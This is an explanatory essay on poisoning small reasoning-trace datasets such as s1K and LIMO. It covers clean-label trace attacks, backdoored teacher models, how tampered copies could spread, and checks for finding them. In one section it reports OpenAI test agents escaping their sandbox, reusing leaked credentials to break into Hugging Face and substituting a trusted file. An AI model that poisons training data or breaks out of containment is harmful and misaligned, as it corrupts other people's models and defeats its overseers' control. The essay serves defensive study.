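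## Why do some altered traces leave the answer unchanged?

Ten altered chemistry traces changed the recommendations in a student's final answers. In an earlier experiment with s1K, published in September 2025, Foerster and colleagues found that 210 poisoned examples changed most of a student's reasoning on certain problems but only a few of its answers. They call it surprisingly difficult to produce a poisoned answer from a poisoned trace.

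### A factorial that turns into something else

The group used four problems, each requiring the last three digits of a product. The first problem multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to x (the factorial x!). The other three multiply the first x Fibonacci, Lucas and Mersenne numbers, respectively.

A poisoned example might contain a question about 20!. Its trace begins with the factorial, then falsely states that the Fibonacci problem is equivalent and gives a solution to that problem. For x = 5, the factorial is 120 but the Fibonacci product is 30. The example still ends with the correct answer for the factorial, so this is clean-label poisoning. The trigger is the problem itself, however a user words it.

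Other examples link Fibonacci to Lucas and Lucas to Mersenne. No single example leads from the first problem to the last, so the student would have to join the links itself. In principle, an attacker could in this way split a harmful line of thought into pieces that each look harmless.

Foerster and colleagues added such examples to the 1,000 in s1K and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for ten passes over the data. They tested it on 100 new values of x for each problem. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on a different problem, and counted an answer as diverted only if it was recognisably about a different problem.

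| Examples per link | Poison count | Poison share | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.0% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 90 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% | 33.3% |
| 40 | 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 150 | 13.0% | 58.0% | 11.75% | 67.5% | 23.3% |
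| 60 | 180 | 15.3% | 57.5% | 13.0% | 66.75% | 36.6% |
| 70 | 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.0% | 68.0% | 33.3% |

The paper labels its largest dose "70×4" (280 poisoned examples) in one place and "70×3" (210) in another. The lower count is almost certainly right, because three links connect the four problems and the paper's calculation of the poison share uses 210. The "×4" seems to refer to the number of problems in the test. Over ten passes, 210 examples give 2,100 exposures, compared with 30 in the textbook experiment.

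The overall trace rate understates how well the student learned the links, because no link leads away from the fourth problem. On the other three problems, 232 of 300 traces (77%) followed a link forwards at the highest dose. But only three traces followed two links, and none followed all three. With two other sets of problems, about intervals and subsequences, the same dose diverted 41% and 36% of traces but only 9% and 8% of answers.

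*Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this attack's success rate as above 80%. That figure fits the rate of diverted traces, but the rate of changed answers was far lower, so the survey's table makes the attack look much stronger than it was.

The poison had little effect on two of the three benchmarks. A clean model trained the same way scored 54.0% on GPQA and 89.0% on MATH500, while the poisoned models scored 54.5–59.1% and 87.2–90.8%. On AIME 2024, all nine poisoned models (the seven in the table and one for each of the other problem sets) scored below the clean model's 43.3%, but the drop didn't grow with the dose. There was also only one clean model, which would have scored highest of the ten about one time in ten even if the poison made no difference.

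### Does the student correct itself?

Foerster and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few answers changed. One is that a reasoning model can detect an inconsistency while thinking and recover. Some traces did ignore the false link or return to the original problem. But only 17 of the student's 680 outputs at the highest dose explicitly discussed the discrepancy. One of these alternated between the two problems, raised the possibility of an error in translation from Chinese, and then solved the wrong problem.

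Self-correction in the trace can't explain the gap between traces and answers, because a trace that returns to the original problem doesn't count as diverted and is excluded from the 63.75%.

Reasoning models also seem to be rather bad at this kind of recovery. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. Some of this text solved a slightly different version of the question, much like a diverted trace. When asked, most models could tell that such text was about a different question, but their accuracy fell steeply when the full text was at the start of their own reasoning. Adding a sentence that prompted the model to think again raised accuracy to at most about half its normal level.

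Yang and colleagues also read 30 outputs in which a 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from inserted text about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its work at least once but checked only details within the wrong problem. When the inserted text was short, larger models recovered less often than smaller ones, and this was also true of students trained on s1K-1.1.

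### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The group's other explanation is that the written trace is only loosely connected to the final answer. In one printed output, the task is to find the fewest of six intervals to remove so that none overlap. The student writes in its trace that this equals the number of meeting rooms needed if the intervals were meetings, and turns to that problem. In the answer section, it goes back to removing intervals and answers 3, although removing two is enough. The meeting-room problem also happens to have the answer 2, so the student would have been right if it had solved that problem correctly and kept the result.

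Foerster and colleagues think the special markers that open the trace and the answer work like switches, because the student learns to associate the first with the diverted reasoning and the second with normal reasoning. A few outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the student often switched to a different problem at each one.

To test the idea, the group used its own marker of meaningless characters. All the models in the table had trained with this marker at the start of the diverted reasoning. Without it, the highest dose diverted 50% of traces instead of 63.75%. Adding the marker to the training answers as well raised the rate of diverted answers from 14% to 19.25%. At 40 examples per link, the rate was 8.25% with the marker in the answers and 5% with no marker at all. The paper calls this an increase of 165%, but it is 65%.

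The group also found that the student's attention to the marker was about three times the average for a token. This is weak evidence that the marker works as a switch, because an ordinary line break got about 2.5 times the average.

The student did switch, but this doesn't explain why the switch led back to the right problem. Reasoning models' answers generally depend on their traces; otherwise, the inserted text in the experiments by Yang and colleagues would have done little harm. A few of those models did recover in the answer section. Of 30 successful outputs, nine worked through the original question again in that section, 16 identified the mistake during the trace, and five seem to have been correct by chance.

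The training data offers a simpler explanation. For a poisoned example with question q, diverted trace c\* and correct answer r, the training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(c^{*} \mid q) \; - \; \log p_\theta(r \mid q, c^{*}) .$$

Lowering the first part teaches the student to divert its trace, and lowering the second teaches it to still answer the original question correctly. The student trained on this pattern 700 times per link (70 examples over ten passes). Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their training should in principle teach the student to ignore the poisoned part of the trace. The student's apparently natural robustness may therefore be mostly a result of the attackers keeping the answers clean.

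The group's most informative experiment supports this. They replaced the clean answers on the last link with answers to the wrong problem and left the other two links unchanged. The student then gave diverted answers 84% of the time on the last link but still averaged 14% on the other two. Other attacks fit the same pattern. ShadowCoT, which pairs corrupted traces with matching wrong answers, has a success rate above 90% in the survey's table. However, anyone who checks the answers can find such examples.

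The mathematical problems may also have been too easy to need a trace. When x is 15 or more, both x! and the Fibonacci product end in 000, so the student could give the right answer with little reasoning, or even after solving the wrong problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because the interval and subsequence problems have no such shortcut and their answers changed even less.

### Why did the textbook reach the answer?

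In the textbook experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues also kept the final answers clean, but they tested the student on different questions from those in its training examples. The ten examples taught it to answer chemistry problems without mentioning the book. None showed a user asking what to read, so the student never practised thinking of the book and then leaving it out of a reading list. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, the student had practised answering three of the four test problems correctly after a diverted trace.

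This is probably the most important difference between the two experiments, though nobody has tested it directly. If this difference does matter most, the student should mention the textbook in its traces on chemistry problems but rarely in its answers. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A test in the other direction would poison traces about one set of problems and then ask about related problems that never appeared in training.

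The two groups also measured success differently. One counted a recommendation if the book's name appeared anywhere in the answer, even if the rest of the answer was unchanged, while the other counted a diverted mathematical answer only if it replaced the correct one.

### New content against old knowledge

The student knew factorials well from pretraining, unlike the fictional textbook. Foerster and colleagues think knowledge this well established is hard to override with fine-tuning. An early version of their attack supports this. Its traces mentioned a false link but didn't act on it, and up to 40 of them per link had no effect, while ten traces that mentioned a book were enough.

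Chaudhari and colleagues come closest to testing this within s1K. Their ten chemistry traces taught the model a new name much more reliably than a false idea. But the false ideas still appeared in 22–43% of answers, a higher rate than the factorial attack achieved with 21 times as many poisoned examples, so established knowledge probably explains only part of the contrast.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect with far more data. For each of 24 false facts, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They tested whether the model used the fact in practical tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. Plausible falsehoods, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, mostly held up, but those that contradict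 basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The claim that a factorial equals a product of Fibonacci numbers is like the gravity example, because anyone can disprove it with small numbers.

Slocum and colleagues also found that longer thinking hardly weakened the false beliefs. They gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think and instructed it to look for contradictions with its existing knowledge. The model rarely revised a conclusion it had reached early in its trace. This is another reason to doubt that self-correction offers much protection, at least against falsehoods that are not absurd. However, they trained the model on documents instead of traces, and on far more text than s1K contains.

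### Linked steps and adapters

Linked steps are harder to teach than one consistent behaviour, and Foerster and colleagues tested this. At the highest dose, single links appeared in 70–80% of the relevant traces, while chains of links almost never appeared. This difficulty explains why the chains failed, but not why most answers stayed correct even when the trace had followed a single link. Each link had 70 examples of its own, seven times as many as the textbook had.

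The training method differed too. Foerster and colleagues lacked the resources for the full s1 recipe, so they trained a LoRA adapter, while Chaudhari and colleagues updated all the weights. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that adapters resist backdoors better than full-weight training, by up to 30% on some tasks. They argue that an adapter restricts how training can change the model, which makes it harder for a trigger to have a separate effect.

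Liang and colleagues ran their main tests on BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, which they used to classify short texts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reasoning traces. They also found that the protection shrinks as the adapter's rank rises. Their default rank was 8, while Foerster and colleagues used 256, with a learning rate ten times that of the s1 recipe. Slocum and colleagues also used adapters, and still implanted false beliefs that persisted when the models were challenged.

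Nobody seems to have repeated the factorial attack with full training, so the adapter may have made some difference. But it is unlikely to be the main reason some answers stayed the same, because the same kind of adapter learned to divert most of the traces. It also learned to divert 84% of the answers on the last link when the training answers were wrong too.

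## How could tampered traces enter a shared dataset, and how far would they spread?

In every experiment described so far, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get tampered traces into a dataset that other people download. Possible entry points range from the websites that supply the questions to the company that hosts the finished files. An attacker would control much more of a trace at some of these points than at others.

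### Questions from the open web

Over half of the questions in s1K's starting pool came from websites where anyone can post a problem. Planting a question there is probably the least effective way to tamper with the dataset, because the teacher model writes the traces and the training loss excludes the question. A planted question could therefore affect the student model only through the teacher's trace. Its wording might lead the teacher to promote a product or make a false claim, but nobody seems to have tested this with a reasoning dataset.

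Planted questions would last longer than planted traces, however. s1K-1.1 kept all 1,000 questions from the first version but replaced every trace with a new one generated by R1, which would have removed any tampered traces.

### A teacher prepared in advance

Whoever controls the teacher model can influence every trace in the set. s1K's teacher was a Gemini model that the Stanford group reached through Google's API, so an outsider had little chance to interfere. LIMO's three teachers are open models, which anyone can modify and republish, and another group might then use the modified version as a teacher.

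In the crude version, the teacher writes the attacker's content into some of its traces, which has the same effect as editing them by hand. A backdoored teacher would be harder to notice. If its trigger never appeared in the questions, the dataset would contain nothing wrong, and the backdoor could reach the student only through normal-looking text.

Ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass from a teacher model to a student through distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six Llama 2 models, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, into clean Llama 2 models. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but no student complied with more than 6%. The trigger words appeared in only about 1% of the distillation data, a general instruction dataset called Alpaca, so the students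 had hardly any chance to learn how the teacher reacted to them.

People tend to distil on the same few public datasets, and an attacker can guess which. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are common in the expected dataset but rarely occur together. The full trigger almost never comes up while the teacher is answering, so its answers look clean. Each word on its own still slightly raises the probability of the unwanted behaviour, and the student picks this up over many examples. When they distilled one Llama 2 model into another, the student complied with 25% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it. For a backdoor that switched answers to French, the rates were 63% and 2%.

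One of the highest figures is misleading. A Qwen student complied with 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, so it had largely lost its refusals instead of learning a backdoor.

An attacker can also prepare one teacher for several datasets. For a student distilled on ShareGPT, a set of real chatbot conversations, the success rate rose from 8% to 60% when the trigger was built for three datasets including ShareGPT instead of for Alpaca alone. The rate for students distilled on Alpaca fell from 24% to 17%.

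Reasoning sets are predictable too, since they draw on a small number of well-known sources such as AIME and MATH. The bigger doubt is about the method of distillation. These students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, typically with a loss such as

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_i \pi_t(i) \log p_t(i),$$

where π_t(i) is the teacher's probability for token i at position t and p_t(i) is the student's. A student of s1K or LIMO learns only from the one token that the teacher happened to write at each position. If a backdoor raises some token's probability by 0.001, the first kind of student gets that information every time. In plain text, the extra token turns up about once in a thousand positions. The average push on the student is the same, but it comes with far more noise, and a thousand examples may be too few to average the noise out.

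*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that plain text, in this case number sequences, can carry a hidden habit from a teacher model to its student. But in the later *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al.), poisoned number lists had an effect only once there were about 500 of them among 100,000 clean ones. A backdoored teacher is therefore a plausible but not yet demonstrated threat to small reasoning datasets.

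### What selection does to the odds

Suppose someone had altered traces in s1K's pool of 59,029 after Gemini wrote them and before the group chose its thousand. If the choice had been random, each example would have had a 1.7% chance of getting in. An attacker would have had to alter about 590 traces, or 1% of the pool, to get an average of ten into the dataset, the number that Chaudhari and colleagues used. To be 95% sure of at least ten, the attacker would have had to alter more than 900.

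Selecting traces without regard to whether they are poisoned keeps the poisoned share at 1% but cuts the number of poisoned traces from 590 to ten. If an attack's success depends mainly on that number, as it seems to for backdoors, this reduction helps the defender a great deal.

In the actual selection, a lottery that strongly favoured the longest traces in each subject filled 616 of the 1,000 places. If there were fifty equally likely subjects, each would get about twelve draws. In a subject with hundreds of questions, a trace of ordinary length would then have almost no chance of being picked. But if an attacker had written the ten longest traces in one subject, about nine of them would be picked on average, and the poisoned share would rise from under 0.02% of the pool to about 0.9% of the finished set.

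This estimate assumes that the ten questions had already passed the difficulty filter. The filter tends to keep questions with wrong reference solutions, because the two Qwen models' correct attempts don't match those solutions, which makes the questions look hard.

LIMO's filter was safer in this respect. It kept only problems that a strong model solved at least once in 32 attempts, and a problem with a wrong recorded answer would rarely pass. LIMO's pool was also much larger. Even if it held ten million problems, a low estimate, choosing 800 at random would take one in 12,500, so an attacker would have to plant 125,000 to expect ten to be chosen. But the final score rewarded length and certain words, so an attacker who knew the formula could have written traces to score well.

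Research on image classifiers gives more direct evidence on whether choosing a subset removes poison. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and compared ways of choosing a subset. When they chose the images the model was least certain about, the poison share fell below 5%. It came close to zero with their preferred measure, which adds up the uncertainty over many passes. This happens because the model quickly learns the link between a trigger and a label, and so becomes confident about the poisoned images early. Choosing images to represent every part of the data made the subset more likely to include poison.

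s1K's selection combined difficulty with variety, so it resembles both methods. But the protective effect in images depends on a model that has trained on the poisoned data, and the Qwen models that judged difficulty had not trained on the pool. They had no reason to be confident about tampered examples. Selection would therefore probably have removed most of the poison that an attacker scattered at random, and concentrated any poison that fitted the rules.

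Muennighoff and colleagues published their rules together with the finished dataset, too late for anyone to exploit them in s1K. The next group to apply those rules to a public pool would be more exposed, because attackers could read them in advance.

### Copies under familiar names

An attacker can also distribute tampered traces without going through the dataset's original authors. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker alters a clean dataset and uploads the result to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets.

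Unofficial copies of s1K already exist on Hugging Face. huihui-ai's *s1K* and smartsurfer's *s1K-1.1* have the same names as the originals. Another user has published versions of s1K and s1K-1.1 with 944, 937 and 902 examples, under names that differ from the original names only by a version number. Nothing suggests that any of these copies is malicious, and researchers often remove examples from a dataset to see what changes. But a malicious copy could look the same in search results.

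A tampered copy would normally reach few people. The three shortened versions had between 17 and 33 downloads each. An impostor who attracts attention can reach many more. In May 2026, a repository posed as an OpenAI tool for removing private information from training data. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), an estimated 244,000 users ran its loader script, which installed software that steals passwords and other credentials. The targets included the kind of people who prepare datasets.

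A dataset of traces can become prominent without a famous owner. In June 2026, the top trending dataset of the 1,059,710 on Hugging Face was Fable-5-traces, a third-party set of 4,670 rows. It had 220 likes but only 41 recorded downloads, so it reached the top of the list well before it was widely used.

### Stolen credentials and the July 2026 break-in

An attacker with the dataset owner's credentials could change the original, and everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the tampered version. An incident in July 2026 came fairly close to this. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them solve the tasks.

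In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the site. The agent confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. In May, agents in an unrelated run had already found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in began when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads to run code on the company's servers. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that handle datasets.

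On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. OpenAI's account is consistent with that. The agents wrote to public datasets, but used them to pass commands to machines they had taken over and to store stolen files. They were trying to pass a test and had no obvious reason to poison anyone's training data.

But Hugging Face gave this assurance four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. A change made with a real user's credentials can also look like the user's own edit. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company revised its public account as the evidence changed. It added findings about customer content on 27 July and later corrected its description of the datasets.

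Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators for the evaluation group METR. They studied what the agents did and why, rather than auditing hosted files. The evidence that public datasets are intact therefore comes mainly from Hugging Face's own checks.

The incident also illustrates what a compromised host could do. OpenAI kept an internal store of software for its test environments, and an agent made it deliver the agent's own file under a trusted file's name. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran the substitute. The same trick on a dataset platform would send tampered traces to people who typed the correct name, without any change to the authors' account.

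Neither the break-in nor the fake OpenAI tool involved poisoned training data, and there appears to be no documented case of anyone tampering with a public reasoning dataset outside an experiment. But a successful attack might never be discovered, because a student model trained on ten tampered traces would still improve on benchmarks.

### How much use do s1K and LIMO get?

Chaudhari and colleagues list monthly Hugging Face downloads for several popular reasoning datasets, as of about January 2026. The table below adds the original LIMO, with a May 2026 figure from *DataHub*, a page run by GAIR, the group that made LIMO. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month.

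| Dataset | Rows | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | 228,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 450,000 | 14,000 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.7 million | 12,000 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| LIMO (original) | 817 | 4,820 |
| s1K | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The first two row counts are about double the numbers in the datasets' names, probably because the repositories store the same examples more than once. The list has no separate entry for s1K-1.1, so it may understate the use of the Stanford questions. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because someone can download a dataset many times and never train a model on it.

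Still, OpenThoughts has 38 times as many downloads as s1K, so the small sets may not be the most attractive targets. That depends on how many traces an attacker would have to alter in the larger set. Ten tampered traces in s1K reach 2,000 downloads a month, or 200 per altered trace. If ten were also enough in OpenThoughts, the figure would be 7,600 per altered trace. If the attacker instead needed to alter 1% of its 114,000 examples, or 1,140 traces, it would be only 67. So s1K would be the better target per altered trace if success depends on the share of examples altered, and OpenThoughts would be better if it depends on the number. For attacks without a trigger, like the textbook recommendation, success could depend on either.

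Developers also tend to make fewer training passes over large datasets, so an attacker might need more than ten tampered traces in OpenThoughts even if success depends on their number rather than their share of the dataset.

Few people seem to use the original student models directly. As of April 2026, the LIMO model that Ye and colleagues released had been downloaded 13 times in the past month. Other users had made three quantised versions of it, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. The research group ML Foundations has also published a model called LIMO, which it apparently trained itself on Ye and colleagues' dataset. cortexso has repackaged the 32-billion-parameter s1 student for ordinary computers as *simplescaling-s1*. A repackaged student would keep whatever behaviour it had learned, and its users might not know which dataset it was trained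 on.

The small sets matter more in research than in commercial products. Muennighoff and colleagues published the s1K paper at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, and released the data and code openly. Other groups, including Yong and Bach and Yang and colleagues, have since run experiments on models trained on s1K. A tampered s1K could distort results like these without reaching a commercial product. It could also affect how researchers judge other datasets, since s1K and LIMO are often used as baselines.

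### After the download

There seems to be no public count of how often s1K or LIMO ends up in larger training mixtures. Poison could survive the mixing, because the student still trains on each tampered trace as many times as before if training makes the same number of passes over the whole mixture.

A mixture of many public reasoning datasets might include both s1K and one of its near-copies, which would duplicate any tampered traces they share. Suppose s1K had ten tampered traces and someone made a 944-example version by removing 56 examples for unrelated reasons. About nine of the ten would remain in that version, so the mixture would have 19 in all. Removing exact duplicates would eliminate the repeats, unless the copy's maker had reformatted the traces.

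Other common steps reduce the number of tampered traces. Keeping a random tenth of s1K would leave one on average. Regenerating every trace with another teacher would remove them all, but it requires running that teacher on every question.

Corrections to a dataset spread poorly. People were still downloading the original LIMO file in May 2026, ten months after the revised set had replaced it, and the original had not changed since February 2025. Fixing a tampered file would not change older downloads, independent copies or models already trained on it. However, a copy made before the tampering would show what the original used to contain.

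A poisoned student can also become a teacher. LIMO used a distilled model this way, with some of its solutions written by a Qwen model distilled from R1. Whether the attacker's behaviour would survive a second round of distillation depends on the questions. A student that recommends a fictional textbook when asked for reading advice is unlikely to mention it when solving mathematics problems. If it did mention the book in chemistry traces, the next dataset would contain tampered traces that no attacker had written, possibly more than the original ten.

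## Is tampering easier to find in a small dataset?

The most obvious advantage a small dataset gives a defender is that one person can read all of it. This would take a few weeks for s1K and would be impossible for a set of 100,000 traces. How much reading helps depends on how many traces the attacker altered and whether the reader would recognise an altered one.

### How much a reviewer has to read

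Suppose a set of n traces contains b tampered ones, and a reviewer reads u traces chosen at random. The chance of reading at least one tampered trace is

$$P = 1 - \binom{n-b}{u} \Big/ \binom{n}{u},$$

where the fraction is the chance that all u traces come from the clean ones. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, worked on the same problem for elections, where officials recheck a sample of precincts for fraud. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad item, Rivest's approximation is

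$$u \approx n\,(1 - e^{-3/b}).$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, because a 95% chance allows one miss in 20. With ten tampered traces, the reviewer has to read 26% of the set, whatever its size. That is 260 traces in s1K (the exact formula gives 258) and about 26,000 in a set of 100,000.

s1K's 4.7 million tokens are roughly 3.5 million words, if a token averages three quarters of a word. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable pace for easy prose, the whole set would take about 250 hours, or a quarter of an hour per trace. Checking the mathematics would take several times longer. The table uses the same quarter of an hour for every trace.

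| Size of set | Tampered traces | Traces to read for a 95% chance | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 59 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 26,000 | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 5,800 | 1,450 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 75 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of tampered traces, as backdoors seem to, checking the small set takes a hundredth of the reading that the large set does. If it needs a fixed share, the attacker has to alter 1,000 traces in the large set to match ten in s1K. The reviewer then reads 300 traces in the large set and 260 in s1K, so the small size hardly helps.

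A reviewer who knew which subject to suspect would have much less to read. s1K's subject labels put organic reactions under biology, which has 41 questions. If all ten tampered traces were there, reading ten of the 41 would be enough. But a reviewer would rarely know where to look, and checking every subject at the same rate would mean reading about a quarter of the set.

### Would the reader recognise one?

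Rivest assumes that whoever checks an item always judges it correctly. If a reader recognises a tampered trace only with probability r, they have a 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ chance of finding at least one of ten tampered traces when they read the entire set. For that chance to reach 95%, r has to be at least 26%.

No one seems to have tested whether human readers can spot tampered reasoning traces. The nearest evidence is a study of images, cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisoned images. If s1K contained ten tampered traces, a reader who recognised 14% of such traces would have a 78% chance of finding at least one by reading the whole dataset. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the annotators' results were close to chance, so many of the images they flagged were presumably clean.

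Images may be a poor guide to reasoning traces, though. The changes to those pictures are too small to see, whereas a tampered trace contains the attacker's content in ordinary words. Chaudhari and colleagues expect human reviewers to notice the abrupt change of subject in their appended traces. The rewritten traces are harder to spot, but they still credit standard chemistry to a named textbook, and a reader who saw the same unfamiliar book in several traces might look it up. A reviewer who reads 260 traces has nearly a four-in-five chance of seeing the book at least twice.

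A false idea is much harder to recognise than a book. To spot a false claim that only benzene-like rings are aromatic, a reviewer would need to know enough chemistry, and few people know all of s1K's fifty or so subjects that well. Nearly half the answers in the set are wrong, so even an expert who noticed the error might take it for an ordinary error by the teacher model.

Finding one tampered trace could make the others much easier to detect. Han and colleagues show this for images with a detector that compares each training image with a small number of examples already verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. With the textbook, a text search would find the other tampered traces.

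### Checking the answers

The simplest automatic check compares each final answer with a reference solution. It can't detect clean-label poisoning, which doesn't change the answer, and it would flag 464 of s1K's examples because their answers are already wrong.

A developer could delete those 464 examples anyway, which would remove nearly half the dataset. If the attacker had chosen the ten poisoned examples without regard to correctness, about five would be deleted and the poison share would stay at about 1%. If the attacker had chosen only examples with correct answers, all ten would remain and their share would rise to 1.9%.

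### Looking for odd text

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two checks on the traces themselves, using 100 tampered and 100 clean ones. The first was perplexity, on the theory that tampered text would be less predictable to a language model. A threshold that caught 15% of the tampered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, so it did no better than deleting traces at random.

Perplexity depends on the average loss over the whole trace, so a short insertion changes it little. If the attacker's content raised the loss by 2 on each of 100 tokens in a 4,700-token trace, the average would rise by only 0.04 and the perplexity by about 4%. Clean traces on different subjects easily differ by more than that.

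The second check used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace's consistency from 1 to 10, with instructions to look for unnecessary changes of direction. The group didn't tell the model what the attacker wanted, since a real defender wouldn't know. A threshold that flagged 2% of clean traces caught 4% of the tampered ones. A looser threshold flagged 14% of clean traces and caught 41% of the appended traces and 18% of the rewritten ones.

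The next table converts these rates into expected counts for s1K with ten tampered and 990 clean traces. The last column gives the expected number of tampered traces in a random sample the same size as the flagged pile.

| Check | Tampered traces caught | Clean traces flagged | Tampered traces in a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 178 | 1.8 |
| Judge, strict threshold | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 |
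| Judge, loose threshold, appended traces | 4.1 | 139 | 1.4 |
| Judge, loose threshold, rewritten traces | 1.8 | 139 | 1.4 |

The judge is useful against appended traces but barely beats chance on rewritten ones, where the difference between 18% and 14% could be luck because there were only 100 traces of each kind. A person who read the roughly 141 flagged traces could expect to find about two tampered ones, hardly more than in 141 random traces. If the developer deleted all the flagged traces, about eight of the ten tampered ones would remain in the dataset.

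Chaudhari and colleagues worry that losing so many clean traces would hurt the student, but they didn't train one on the filtered set. The loss may be tolerable, since Kopiczko and colleagues got good results by training on 400 traces for many passes. The amount of poison left after filtering is a bigger problem.

The clean traces came from physics, mathematics, biology and crosswords, while the tampered ones were all chemistry, so the difference in subject could have helped or hindered both checks. The judge detected rewritten traces more easily when the added content was about online privacy than when it was about chemistry. The judge was a 2025 model, and a stronger one might do better.

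More importantly, both checks were applied to one trace at a time. A small dataset makes it practical to look for patterns across traces. A program could list every name that appears in at least five traces, and for a thousand traces a person could read the whole list. A fictional textbook credited in ten chemistry solutions would be on it. In a set of 100,000 traces, far more harmless names would pass the same threshold.

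Some evidence suggests that counting words works when the poison contains a distinctive string. In a control experiment for *Phantom Transfer*, a word-frequency filter caught every example containing a made-up trigger word and flagged no clean ones. But the same kind of filter caught none of the poisoned examples in another dataset, about Israeli dishes, though a model judge caught them all. A false belief expressed in varied wording could also escape a word count.

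### Poison that nobody can point to

The main attack in *Phantom Transfer* is much harder to filter out. It passes on a teacher model's admiration for a target, such as the United Kingdom, through answers that never mention the target. The paper tests 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data.

A judge that was given the target, the method, the teacher model and examples of what to look for caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which the ordinary judge flagged clean ones. A small model trained to recognise this poison from real examples stopped only one of four attacks. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that its researchers can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

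On average, paraphrasing weakened the attack more than the paper suggests, though it didn't reliably stop it. The researchers had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer, and they call the resulting reductions marginal. They tested four targets on two GPT-4.1 models, asking each student 50 questions about its favourites. Averaged over these eight cases, the students named the target 58% of the time after a random tenth of the data was removed, 51% after the informed judge had filtered it, and 36% after paraphrasing. In one case the rate fell from 78% to 24%, while in another it rose from 36% to 52%.

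These results don't transfer easily to ten tampered traces, because all of the data in the main experiments was poisoned, as were half of the 50,000 examples in the backdoor version. When a judge removes 6% of a fully poisoned dataset, every remaining example is still poisoned. The attack also depended on the share of poisoned data, and nothing suggests that content this faint would work in ten examples out of a thousand.

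An attacker limited to ten traces probably has to write something more explicit, which makes it easier to find. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues fit this, since the content in their number lists was well hidden and it took about 500 examples to have any effect. But an attacker who publishes a whole reasoning set, or controls its teacher, could poison every trace in it, and someone who read all thousand might find nothing. No one knows whether a thousand such traces would be enough to change a student.

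Paraphrasing would do even less against the textbook. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a trace, including the book it recommends.

### Writing every trace again

Regeneration differs from paraphrasing because the new teacher sees only the question. Regeneration discards whatever the attacker wrote, so the defender doesn't need to find it first. Muennighoff and colleagues did this for other reasons when they made s1K-1.1, which was ready a week after s1K. A set of 100,000 examples would need a hundred times as much output from the teacher.

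Regenerating the traces leaves any tampered questions in place and requires the defender to trust the new teacher. The choice of teacher also affects quality. Muennighoff and colleagues got a worse student with Claude 3.7 as the teacher than with R1. A developer who downloaded a dataset for its unusually good traces might lose that advantage by regenerating them.

The new traces could also help find an attack. If the old traces for ten chemistry questions credit the same book and the new ones never mention it, the difference is easy to see. False ideas would be harder to separate from the teacher's ordinary mistakes, because two teachers often disagree.

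### Keeping a reviewed copy

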